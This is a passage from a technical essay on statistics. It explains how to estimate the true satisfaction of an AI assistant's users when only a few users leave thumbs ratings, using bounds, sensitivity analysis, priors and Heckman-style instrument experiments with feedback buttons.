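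An analyst can use the text to remove most of the error if it almost determines whether users are satisfied. Suppose the analyst uses the text to sort the replies in the running example into two groups, averages the ratings in each group, and weights the averages by group size. Within each group, dissatisfied users are still five times as likely to rate as satisfied users. If 99% of users are satisfied in one group and 1% in the other, the estimate is 77%, close to the true 80%. If the groups are 90% and 40% satisfied, the estimate is only 54%.

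How well text predicts satisfaction depends on whose satisfaction it is. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users. Two language models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 and 0.85, about as strongly as the people's ratings correlated with one another. These people had only read the transcripts, so they had no more information about the conversations than the models did. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that a language model's direct estimate of satisfaction explained only 5–10% of the variance in human judgments, even after calibration to each judge. A calibrated method that asked the model about eight narrower qualities explained about three-quarters of the variance.

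Predictions were much worse when people judged work done for themselves. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers who used an AI tool to write reports tailored to their interests. Language models never predicted the researchers' satisfaction better than always guessing the more common answer would. The researchers noticed problems such as a profile that overstated their expertise, which is hard to detect without knowing the person. The study is small and concerns personalised tools, where private knowledge probably matters more than usual.

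The assumption that feedback is missing at random (MAR) is most plausible when the conversation records the outcome, for example when a programmer writes that the tests now pass or pastes the same error again. It is least plausible when someone asks one question, reads the answer and leaves, because satisfied and dissatisfied users can write identical text.

Developers also need a way to estimate satisfaction from text. A model trained on volunteered ratings learns the raters' 44%. Asking a general-purpose language model to judge the conversations adds information from outside the log, and developers have to assume that the model's judgments are accurate for silent users.

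Adjusting for more of the logged data can even create bias. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and satisfaction has no effect on who rates, so the average rating is correct. Half of users are talkative and rate 3% of replies, while the rest are quiet and rate 1%. Talkative users always send another message, but quiet users do so only when dissatisfied. The log does not record who is talkative. If the analyst averages the ratings separately for conversations with and without another message, then weights each average by its share of conversations, the estimate rises to 85%. This happens because the satisfied users who send another message are all talkative, so they rate more often than the dissatisfied users who do, some of whom are quiet.

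Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking whether the estimate changes as topics become finer. A large change is a warning, but stability is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. If all topics in the running example have the same quality and the same rating rates, the estimate stays at 44% however finely the analyst divides them.

### Answers that depend on the shape of a curve

Some models produce a definite answer from the log alone by assuming a mathematical form for satisfaction and for the chance that a user rates. Suppose satisfaction is a score on a continuous scale and an analyst assumes that all users' scores follow a bell curve. If the log has fewer low scores than the curve predicts, the analyst can attribute the shortage to unhappy users who stayed silent and estimate how many there were. But low scores might be just as rare among all users, in which case silence did not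 cause the shortage.

Even knowing that scores follow a bell curve may not be enough to tell what silent users thought. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (Miao, Ding and Geng, 2015) gives an example in which the chance of a rating follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The ratings are exactly the same, averaging 1.5, whether the average score among all users is 1 and happier users are more likely to rate, or the average is 2 and happier users are less likely to rate.

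If the analyst instead uses a probit curve, which has almost the same S shape, the data do determine the average. The relevant difference is how fast the curves approach zero, so the answer depends on the behaviour of users who almost never rate. The economist James Heckman's selection model, covered in a later section, can rely on the same kind of assumption. Knowing whether happier users rate more or less often would also determine the average in this example, but only if the bell curve is right. Thumbs ratings provide even less information, because they give only a single percentage and not a distribution whose shape the analyst could use.

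Software for such models can test MAR against MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the result is valid only if the assumed MNAR model is correct. Nan Laird, a statistician who worked on these methods, says in *A Conversation with Nan Laird* (2015) that the approach is appealing because it uses familiar models, but "it is not really possible to test it empirically".

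## How far can bounds and prior knowledge narrow the answer?

The log rules out very few possibilities about silent users. In the running example, anywhere from 0.8% to 99% of users could be satisfied. If an analyst also knows that dissatisfied users are between one and six times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the range narrows to 44–83%. Most of the narrowing comes from this outside knowledge, so the narrower range is only as reliable as that knowledge.

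### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski pioneered this kind of calculation in the late 1980s. The running example has 80 thumbs up and 9,820 silent users. If every silent user was dissatisfied, only 80 of the 10,000 replies were satisfactory, or 0.8%. If every silent user was satisfied, 9,900 were, or 99%. The gap between these bounds is 98.2 percentage points, which is the share of users who stayed silent. More traffic narrows the gap only if a larger share of users rate.

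*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a US presidential poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, about 1.4%. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the people who didn't take part, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 50.1%, and its margin of error is 49.3 points.

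Pollsters usually try to correct for missing answers with *post-stratification*. They sort respondents into groups, such as age bands, average the answers in each group, and weight each average by the group's share of the population. Dominitz and Manski show that this does not narrow the worst-case range, because the people who didn't answer in each group might all be satisfied or all dissatisfied. Combined across the groups, these possibilities still span the same 98.2 points. Post-stratification helps only if the analyst assumes something about the people in each group who didn't answer.

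Even a loose assumption can greatly reduce the margin of error. If Trump's support among the people who didn't take part was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If his support among them was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5% with a margin of error of 5.1 points, and his lead becomes a near tie.

### A range for the rate ratio

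For thumbs ratings, it is often easier to assume something about the rate ratio κ. The true odds of satisfaction are κ times the odds of a thumbs up among ratings, or 0.8κ in the running example.

| κ | Satisfied users |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 89% |

The worst-case bounds correspond to extreme values of κ that few developers would find believable. For 99% of users to be satisfied, κ would have to be about 124, and every dissatisfied user would have to leave a rating. For only 0.8% to be satisfied, satisfied users would have to be 99 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

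The lower limit of 1 matters as much as the upper limit of 6, and it isn't always justified. Listeners to Yahoo!'s radio service were far more likely to have rated songs they loved than songs they hated. In the sample of rated Claude interactions described earlier, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs up. If κ for that sample could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6, between 66% and 96% of users were satisfied.

*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) suggests using knowledge of the overall outcome rate to choose a plausible range. For example, if an earlier survey indicates that 70–85% of users are satisfied, κ in the running example must lie between 2.9 and 7.1. The analyst could apply this range to later months or to individual topics if rating habits are the same there. Randomly solicited ratings, covered in a later section, can measure κ directly.

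### Tilting models

Statisticians who study clinical trials use a more general version of this method. In *Adjusting for Nonignorable Drop-Out Using Semiparametric Nonresponse Models*, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) analyzed an AIDS trial in which some patients dropped out. They could not learn from the data how strongly dropout depended on the missing outcomes, so they proposed treating the strength of this dependence as known and repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values.

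The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) sets out a simple form of the model. In the notation used here, it is

log odds of silence = *h*(*X*) + α*Y*.

The function *h* describes how silence depends on the recorded facts, and α describes how much it also depends on satisfaction. If α is zero, ratings are missing at random. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model implies that

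odds of satisfaction among silent users = e^α × odds among raters with the same *X*.

This is called a tilting model because it tilts the raters' distribution towards or away from satisfaction. In the running example, the odds of satisfaction are 7,920 to 1,900 (4.2) among silent users and 0.8 among raters, so e^α is 5.2. This value is close to κ because so few users rate.

To use the model, the analyst picks a value of α and finds the *h* that makes the ratings' weights add up to the total number of replies. With e^α = 5.2, this gives the correct weights of 100 and 20 from the earlier section on weighting, and so the correct 80%. The analyst then repeats the calculation for other values of α, all of which fit the log equally well.

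The tilt can also vary with the recorded facts, for instance if dissatisfied programmers complain more readily than dissatisfied poets. This is more realistic, but it gives the analyst more numbers to choose. Maity (2025), in *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts*, tries to estimate a variable tilt from the data by finding weights that make the recorded features of the rated cases match those of the unrated ones. Maity shows that two different tilts can sometimes match equally well, and gives a condition that rules this out. Analysts can in principle check that condition, but they still have to assume the tilt's mathematical form.

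Sensitivity analysis doesn't determine which assumption is right. In a comment on the 1999 paper, Fan and Zhang (1999) warned that different assumptions about dropout can change the results significantly. They called adjusting for such data one of the most debatable subjects in statistics.

### Worst-case weights for recommender systems

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how wrong an estimated probability can be. According to Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, it assumes that the odds ratio between the estimated probability and the true one is not too far from 1. Applied to ratings, the true odds that a user rates must be at most Γ times the estimated odds, and at least 1/Γ times. If π̂ is the estimated propensity, the correct weight for a rating then lies between

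1 + (1/π̂ − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/π̂ − 1)Γ.

In the running example, the estimated propensity is 1.8% for everyone, while the true propensities are 1% and 5%, so Γ must be at least 2.9. With Γ = 3, each weight lies between 19 and 165. Since the weights must add up to 10,000, between 15% and 81% of users are satisfied. This range is wider than 44–83% because Γ allows for errors in either direction, while a κ of at least 1 assumes that dissatisfied users rate at least as often as satisfied ones.

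*Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this model into a training method for recommender systems. The method is meant to handle unrecorded causes of both exposure and feedback, such as the shopper's wealth in an earlier example. Training alternates between adjusting the weights within their limits to make the recommender's loss as large as possible and updating the recommender to reduce that loss.

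A weakness of this basic version is that its exact worst case gives every rating its largest allowed weight, because the loss on a rating is never negative. When all ratings have the same estimated propensity, as in the running example, this multiplies every weight by the same number, so the recommender would learn essentially what it learned before. In practice, the alternating steps may stop short of the exact worst case.

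Ding and colleagues' "benchmarked" version instead measures how much better or worse a new model does than an existing one on each rating. The worst-case weights are then large for ratings where the new model does worse and small for those where it does better. The new model counts as an improvement only if it does better overall under these weights. Ding and colleagues prove that such a model is better than the old one if there is enough data and the true weights lie within the limits.

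They tested both versions on the Yahoo and Coat ratings and on data from a video-sharing platform. The table shows the AUC on randomly chosen items, calculated for each user and then averaged.

| Method | Yahoo | Coat | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Worst-case weights | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Worst-case weights with a benchmark | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.675 |

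In another test, they hid between 10% and 80% of the positive ratings in the Yahoo training data. Hiding 80% of them multiplies κ by five. Both versions beat ordinary weighting at every level, and the margin was usually widest when the largest share was hidden.

Ding and colleagues used some of the random ratings to choose the methods' settings, so these results don't show that a log alone is enough. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* points out that we can't confirm from the data whether the true propensities lie within the limits. If they don't, the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation*.

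Another criticism is that the same value of Γ applies to every user and item. *PUID* (2026) argues that a single value is too small for users with sparse profiles, whose behaviour depends more on unrecorded facts, and too large for users with detailed ones. Chat logs vary in a similar way, from a single anonymous question to a long conversation where the user explains what went wrong.

### Tipping points

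Developers often don't need an exact figure for quality to make a decision. A *tipping-point analysis* finds how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026), which concerns patients' reports of their own health, phrases the question as "how wrong would MAR need to be for our conclusion to change?"

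Suppose a team will expand a product only if at least 75% of its users are satisfied, which means odds of 3 to 1. The odds among the ratings are 0.8, so the tipping point is

κ = 3 / 0.8 = 3.75.

The team could report that 44% of the ratings were positive, and that the product meets its target if dissatisfied users are at least 3.75 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. With only 180 ratings, the 95% interval for this tipping point is about 2.8 to 5.1. More ratings would narrow the interval, but the team would still have to judge whether κ is above the tipping point.

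*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026) notes that trying a grid of values often reveals tipping points too. In the table of κ values above, satisfaction passes 75% between κ = 3 and κ = 4. Readers with different targets can use a table like this to find their own tipping points.

In the running example, the weighted and unweighted averages are both 44%. The registry paper cautions that such agreement is not formal evidence that data are missing at random, so it is no reason to skip this step.

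### Comparing two models

A shared κ does not change the ranking of two assistants, just as it does not change the ranking of replies. A comparison can therefore be reliable even when we don't know the quality of either assistant.

In an earlier example, the old model satisfied 80% of users and the new one 85%, and 44% and 53% of their ratings were thumbs up. If the analyst knows only that κ is the same for both models and lies between 1 and 6, the new model is better by 4 to 9 percentage points, ignoring sampling error. If κ can differ between the models within that range, the old model's quality lies between 44% and 83% and the new one's between 53% and 87%, so either could be better.

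The National Research Council recommends checking this in clinical trials by giving each treatment group its own sensitivity value and repeating the comparison over many pairs of values. Here, the result depends only on the ratio of the two κ values. The new model is better unless its κ is below about 71% of the old model's. If the old model's κ is 5, the tipping point for the new model's κ is about 3.5.

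A shared κ is most plausible when the product randomly assigns users to the two models and shows them the same buttons, and the models write in a similar style. It is less plausible if one model has an agreeable style that discourages complaints.

The same calculation shows how much κ can vary before a reward model's ranking becomes uncertain. If κ can be anywhere from 1 to 6 for each reply, one reply is certain to be better than another only if its odds of a thumbs up are more than six times as high. To be certainly better than a reply with 44% positive ratings, another reply would need more than 83%. If the analyst can argue that κ differs by at most a factor of 1.5 between the two replies, 55% is enough.

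### Using a prior instead of a range

A range doesn't show which of its values an analyst may think more likely. *Incorporating prior beliefs about selection bias into the analysis of randomized trials* (2003) argues that some decision makers want a single summary, and provides one by putting a prior distribution on the parameters that the data cannot determine. For example, an analyst might think that κ is probably around 2.5 and almost certainly between 0.8 and 8. If we draw many values of κ from such a distribution and use each to correct the 44%, we get a median quality of 67% and a 95% range of about 38–87%. This range would stay nearly as wide with a million ratings, because its width comes mainly from uncertainty about κ.

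Morandi and Viswanathan apply this idea to assistants. Their method uses a language model to turn each user message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages have similar numbers, and then groups the messages into topics with a clustering algorithm. As in post-stratification, it estimates quality for each topic and weights each estimate by the topic's share of traffic.

For each topic, the preferred model estimates quality, how often satisfied users rate, and κ. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning it treats the topics as related, so it uses information from other topics to avoid extreme estimates for those with few ratings.

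Borrowing between topics doesn't supply the missing information about silent users, so Morandi and Viswanathan add priors on rating habits. They assume that satisfied users typically rate about 7% of replies, with a one-standard-deviation band of 4–11%, and they centre κ on 2.5, with a band of 1.4–4.6. They put only a vague prior on quality.

They tested the method in the UltraFeedback simulation described in the previous section. They took 5,000 messages with four replies each and counted replies that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. The clustering algorithm found 18 topics, including coding help, factual questions and creative writing. For each topic, the simulation drew a rating rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12% and a κ between 1 and 10. Simulated users rated about 17% of the replies, compared with 0.6% for Google's coding assistant.

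The true quality was 62.5%. The raw average of the ratings was 26%, and inverse propensity weighting by topic raised it to 38%. The model with priors on rating habits gave 55%, with a 95% interval of 38–72%.

Morandi and Viswanathan then varied the largest κ that the simulation could draw. The table shows each method's error in percentage points.

| Largest κ | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Priors on rating habits |
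|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In 50 repeats of the main test, each with new rating habits and new simulated ratings, the preferred model's 95% interval always contained the true quality. The interval from a hierarchical model that assumed ratings were missing at random within topics never did. But the preferred model's estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs, and its intervals were typically 40 points wide, compared with 6 for the other model.

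### How much the priors contribute

The test favoured the method because the priors closely matched the simulation. The simulated rating rates for satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly the centre of the prior. Morandi and Viswanathan say that they calibrated this 7% on the simulator. The simulated κ had a median of 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. The 50 successful intervals therefore show that the method works when a company already has a good idea of its users' rating habits.

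A simple correction does about as well as the full model in the main test. Weighting by topic gives 38%, or odds of 0.61. Multiplying these odds by 2.5, the centre of the prior on κ, gives 60%, which is closer to the true 62.5% than the full model's 55%. One run can't show which method is better in general, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes from the assumed κ rather than the rest of the model. The full model has the advantage of giving an interval.

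When the simulated users' satisfaction has no effect on whether they rate, the priors make the estimate less accurate. In the first row of the table, the preferred model's error is 12.5 points, five times that of the raw average. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and attribute it to priors that build in an expectation of some satisfaction bias. They state in the abstract that the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points across the whole range of bias, but in their results it was off by only 2.5 points at the lowest setting.

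The method also left out 49% of the replies, because the clustering algorithm couldn't assign their messages to a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that forcing these messages into topics would blur the topics or create groups too small to estimate. When they doubled the minimum topic size, the methods still ranked in the same order. But a company wants to know the quality of all the replies, and unusual requests may be the ones an assistant handles worst. If the estimate of 55% applies to the other 51% of replies and nothing is known about those left out, overall quality could be from 28% to 77%.

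A live product has no simulator to supply the priors, so Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that the company assume about half of its replies are satisfactory and set κ to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. In the running example, this gives 100/80 = 1.25. Correcting the ratings with this κ gives a quality of exactly 50%, which is what the company assumed. Any other counts would also give 50%, because κ is calculated to make the assumption true.

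They argue that this is not circular because the shortcut sets only the centre of a wide prior. They calculate that if there are twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up, a quality between 30% and 70% implies a κ between 0.9 and 4.7. They say this range fits comfortably within the prior's one-standard-deviation band, but by their own figures that band runs only from 1.4 to 4.6. They also call 30–70% a wider range than is reasonable for any commercial product, although the deployed system they cite had an estimated quality of 83%.

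In the running example, the prior is not wide enough for the 95% interval to include the true value of 80%. The interval runs from roughly 30% to 75% with the shortcut's centres, the paper's prior widths, a single topic and a flat prior on quality.

Their more general defence is that the priors describe the feedback channel, not the assistant. They rejected an informative prior on quality because it would assume the answer. Putting priors on the channel instead is an advantage if a company has learned its users' rating habits from some other source. But once the ratings are observed, each value of κ implies one value of quality, so a belief about κ is also a belief about quality.

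They also expect the priors to carry over to new versions of an assistant as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. But a more agreeable version could lower κ even with the same buttons, and the old prior would then make that version look better than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to try different prior centres and to distrust the result if it changes a lot. In the running example, raising κ from 1.25 to 5 raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

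## Can changes to the feedback prompt reveal what silent users thought?

A company can learn something about its silent users by changing how readily users give feedback. Suppose it shows a random half of its users more prominent thumbs buttons. The extra ratings come from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. In the running example, this experiment gives the correct quality estimate of 80%, but only if the prominent buttons raise the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users by the same number of percentage points. Under other published assumptions, the same ratings give an estimate of about 97%.

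### Heckman's selection model

The statistical method behind this idea is the selection model that James Heckman published in 1979. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2024), in *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, describe it as a pair of equations. In the notation used here, they are

satisfaction = β*X* + ε

willingness to rate = γ*X* + δ*Z* + *u*.

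A user leaves a rating if their willingness is above zero. *Z* is a variable that affects only willingness, such as the prominence of the buttons. The errors ε and *u* stand for everything the log doesn't record. They are normally distributed and can be correlated. If the correlation is negative, users who are unusually willing to rate tend to be less satisfied than we would predict from the log.

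Under these assumptions, the average satisfaction of users who rate is

β*X* + ρσλ,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors and σ is the standard deviation of ε. The last term is the correction for selection. Its factor λ, the *inverse Mills ratio*, measures how far the raters' average *u* lies above everyone's average, in standard deviations. It depends only on the share of such users who rate. If 1.8% rate, λ is 2.46. If 6.8% rate, it is 1.93, and if everyone rates, it is zero.

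Heckman's procedure first uses all the replies to estimate how the chance of a rating depends on *X* and *Z*, and calculates λ for each reply. It then regresses the ratings on *X* and λ, using only the rated replies. Including λ accounts for the selection, so β describes all users.

Suppose users give scores out of ten instead of thumbs. With plain buttons, 1.8% of users leave a score and the average is 4.54. With prominent buttons, 6.8% do and the average is 5.07. The average rose by 0.53 as λ fell by 0.53 to 1.93, so the model predicts that the average would rise by another 1.93 if λ fell to zero. The estimated average for all users is therefore 7.0, although neither group of raters averaged much above 5.

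### Why the model needs an instrument

Heckman's model can produce an answer without *Z* because it treats satisfaction as linear in the recorded facts, while λ follows a curve. A regression can in principle use that curvature to separate the two. But λ is almost linear at the rating rates typical of chat products. As the rate rises from 0.6% to 6.7%, λ falls from 2.82 to 1.94, and at the midpoint of the willingness scale it is within 0.01 of a straight line between those values. The estimate then depends on a slight curvature whose shape comes from the assumed normal distribution. Bailey (2025) writes in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* that researchers recognise that such models perform poorly without an instrument.

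An instrument changes λ without changing satisfaction, so the analyst no longer has to rely on the curvature of λ. The assumed normal distribution still matters because it determines how far to extend the fitted line beyond the rating rates in the experiment.

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are harder to analyse than numerical scores. The usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, the bivariate probit, assumes that a user is satisfied if a hidden, normally distributed variable passes a threshold. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, point out that yes-or-no data contain too little information to estimate the overall level without assuming the shape of the distribution.

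### An experiment with the thumbs buttons

The prominence of the feedback buttons is a natural instrument for a chat product. The company could make the buttons larger, put a short question beside them, or cut the number of clicks needed. To be a valid instrument, the change must affect how often users rate without affecting how satisfied they are with the reply. The company also has to assign it at random, so that the two groups of users start out alike. Randomising by user is better than randomising by reply, since someone who has seen the larger buttons once may look for them again.

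The table shows the experiment in the running example, where 80% of users are satisfied in both groups.

| | Plain buttons | Prominent buttons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Thumbs up per reply | 0.8% | 4.8% | 4.0 points |
| Thumbs down per reply | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 71% | |

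The company sees only the last three rows, but these are enough to show that the feedback is selective. If raters were a fair sample of users in both groups, the positive share would be the same in both, apart from chance. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) proposes this comparison as a general test for surveys with randomised incentives.

The ratings do not yet determine quality, because the two groups supply only four numbers, the rates of thumbs up and thumbs down in each. There are five unknowns, namely the share of satisfied users and the four rating rates in the first two rows. The experiment alone narrows the worst-case bounds only from 0.8–99% to 4.8–98%.

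One more assumption closes the gap. If prominence adds the same number of points, *d*, to both groups' rating rates, then

increase in thumbs up = *q* × *d*

increase in thumbs down = (1 − *q*) × *d*,

and the share of satisfied users is 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.0) = 80%. In effect, the assumption is that the extra raters are a fair sample of all users, even though the usual raters are not.

Suppose instead that making the prompt more prominent triples both rating rates, to 2.4% thumbs up and 3.0% thumbs down per reply. The positive share stays at 44%, and the new figures fit the earlier 80% and 20% worlds equally well, so the experiment doesn't help determine quality. The test for selective feedback would also fail to detect any selection, despite a κ of 5.

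A user may have to notice the rating buttons and also feel moved to press one. If larger buttons double the chance that a user notices them, whatever the user thought of the reply, then satisfied and dissatisfied users both become twice as likely to leave a rating. Just making the buttons easier to see could therefore be the least informative change a company could make.

### Published restrictions

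Statisticians have proposed several assumptions to supply the missing piece. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth (2017), in *A general instrumental variable framework for regression analysis*, assume that the size of the selection bias does not depend on the instrument. For an average, Gkatzionis and colleagues write this restriction as

average among raters − average among silent users = δ(*X*),

which may vary with the recorded facts but has to be the same for every value of *Z*. (This δ is unrelated to the coefficient in Heckman's equation.) The restriction does not hold in the example. The raters are 36 points less satisfied than the silent users with plain buttons, but only 10 points less with prominent ones. An analyst who imposed it anyway would calculate that 558% of users are satisfied. That is at least an obvious warning.

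Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth also provide a version in log odds, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better. It requires the gap in log odds between raters and silent users to be the same for both kinds of button.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, work out exactly when an instrument is enough to identify quality. Two descriptions of the users can differ in both satisfaction and rating rates yet produce identical data. This happens when, for every opinion and every value of the instrument, multiplying the share of users who hold that opinion by their rating rate gives the same number in both descriptions. The data identify quality if the analyst's assumptions rule out every such pair. Tripling both rates does not meet this requirement, because it allows both the 80% world and the 20% world.

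A logistic model in which satisfaction and the instrument do not interact does meet it:

log odds of rating = γ₀ + γ₁*Z* + γ₂*Y*, for users with the same *X*.

Satisfaction can affect who rates, but its effect on the log-odds of rating must be the same under both kinds of button. For thumbs, this is equivalent to the log-odds version of Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth's restriction. Bailey estimates such a model by weighting the rated cases so that they add up to everyone invited and the weighted average answer is the same in both randomised groups.

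In the running example, the logistic model estimates quality at 97.5%. It fits the data perfectly, but it implies that 40% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down under plain buttons and 81% under prominent ones. Few people who run a chat product would find those rates plausible. Even when the model is right, low rating rates provide little information for the estimate, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. If prominent buttons doubled everyone's odds of rating, thumbs up would rise by a factor of 1.98 and thumbs down by 1.90, and the estimate would depend entirely on the difference between those two factors.

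Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, instead assume that the probability of silence is the product of two factors, one that depends on the instrument and one that depends on the user's unrecorded traits. This means that prominent buttons lead the same fraction of would-be silent users to rate, whatever those users thought. The estimated share of silent users who were satisfied is then the increase in thumbs up divided by the increase in all ratings, 4.0 / 5.0 = 80%. Including the users who rated gives 79.4% overall. This estimate is slightly off because the buttons in the example lead 5.1% of silent satisfied users to rate and 5.3% of silent dissatisfied ones.

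| Assumption about prominent buttons | Estimated quality |
|---|---|
| Add equal points to both rating rates | 80% |
| Persuade an equal fraction of silent users in both groups | 79% |
| Multiply both groups' odds of rating equally | 97.5% |
| Shift willingness in a bivariate probit model | about 97% |
| Leave the gap between raters and silent users unchanged, in points | 558% (impossible) |
| Multiply both rating rates equally | contradicted by the ratings |

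The example favours the assumptions at the top because its invented numbers add five points to each rate. A real company would not know which row describes its users. Testing a third version of the buttons would help. If each step up in prominence adds equally to both rates, the positive share of the extra ratings must be the same at each step. A changing share would refute that assumption, while a constant share would support it for the users who responded but not for those who ignored every version.

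### From persuaded users to silent ones

One conclusion requires far fewer assumptions. Dutz and colleagues show that if everyone who would rate with plain buttons would also rate with prominent ones, the ratio of increases gives the average among the people whom the change persuaded to rate. Here, 80% of those users were satisfied. They make up 5% of all users, and another 1.8% would have rated anyway. The remaining 93.2% stay silent either way, so the company can only estimate their satisfaction by extrapolating.

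Dutz and colleagues tested such extrapolation in a survey where official records showed who had a job, even among people who didn't respond. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions online about their work during the first Covid lockdown. It randomly offered some of them a 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, which raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%. The table shows estimates of employment before the lockdown.

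| Method | Employed |
|---|---|
| Official records (the truth) | 57% |
| Participants offered no incentive | 63% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30–83% |
| Bounds using the random incentives | 34–83% |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 77% |
| Heckman-type selection model | 83% |

Both extrapolations were further from the truth than the uncorrected average. People who took part because of the incentive were more likely to have jobs than those who took part without one, so the models predicted even higher employment among the remaining non-participants, but employment in that group was actually lower. Dutz and colleagues suspect that many of these non-participants had never seen the invitation. People who answered only after a late reminder had lower employment and earnings, the opposite of those who joined for the incentive. When the researchers modelled unawareness and unwillingness separately, their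 estimates came closer to the truth.

Silent users of an assistant could differ in the same way. Some never notice the feedback buttons, and others notice them but see no reason to press one. Larger buttons would mostly bring in people who had overlooked them, while a simpler form might bring in people who had found responding too much trouble. If these two groups differ in satisfaction, extrapolating from each experiment would give a different answer. The extrapolation would also have to cover a far larger share of people than in Norway, where about half of those invited took part.

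### Weak effects and annoying prompts

An instrument is *weak* if it barely changes how often people rate. With 10,000 replies for each kind of button, the estimate of 80% in the running example has a standard error of about 3 points. If the prominent buttons raised each rating rate by only half a point instead of five points, the standard error would be about 24 points, and the company would need about 66 times as many replies to bring it back to 3 points. In the Norwegian survey, the incentive raised participation by six points, and the estimated employment rate of the people who took part because of it was 102%, with a standard error of 20 points.

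A large chat product could collect enough replies to overcome this noise, but more data would not help if the prompt itself changes satisfaction, for instance by interrupting people's work. Suppose the prominent buttons lower satisfaction from 80% to 78%. With the original five-point effect on rating rates, the estimate falls to 76%. With the half-point effect, it falls to 64%, because the drop in satisfaction accounts for much of the difference between the groups. A gentle prompt is therefore less likely to annoy anyone, but if it does, the same drop in satisfaction distorts its estimate more.

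Random assignment doesn't rule out this problem, since it guarantees only that the groups were alike before they saw the buttons. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that an analyst can test whether an instrument affects who responds, but not whether it is unrelated to the outcome. The company could check whether users with the prominent buttons leave sooner or return less often. A difference would suggest that the buttons irritate users, but finding none wouldn't rule that out, because an irritated user may still come back.

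A prompt might also change what people report. In Norway, 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records, and this rate barely varied with the incentive. But those were questions of fact. If a user presses a button just to clear a prompt off the screen, there is no record to check the rating against.

Prompts during a conversation add another complication, because they can affect whether the user continues and which replies come next. Wang and colleagues point out that existing methods using instruments handle single decisions, not sequences.

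### Evidence from health surveys and polls

Companies routinely test changes to their interfaces, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies this kind of analysis to an assistant's feedback buttons. So far it has mostly been applied to surveys, few of which had known true values to check the results against.

HIV surveys are a common case because people who suspect they are infected may refuse a test. McGovern and colleagues studied a rural district of South Africa where 45% of women and 33% of men agreed to be tested in 2010. Late in the year, interviewers began offering households a food voucher. Of the women tested, 27% had HIV. A standard correction that assumed results were missing at random gave an estimate of 28% for all women, while a selection model that used the voucher and the interviewer's identity as instruments gave 37%, with an interval of 33–41%.

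The results for men were much less clear. Their estimated rate was 21% with interviewers as the instrument and 33% with the voucher, and the voucher estimate had an interval of 19% to 46%. The voucher was not randomised either, although McGovern and colleagues argue that its timing made it nearly as good as randomised.

Interviewers are a useful instrument only if managers don't match them to particular people. In *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel, 2019), Tchetgen Tchetgen describes a Zambian survey in which using interviewer characteristics as an instrument raised the estimated HIV rate among men from 12.2% to 21.1%. Managers had assigned the interviewers at random, but he warns that the method would mislead if they sent their best interviewers to areas where refusals and infections were both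 common. A chat company would face the same problem if it introduced new feedback buttons first in the countries where its assistant worked worst.

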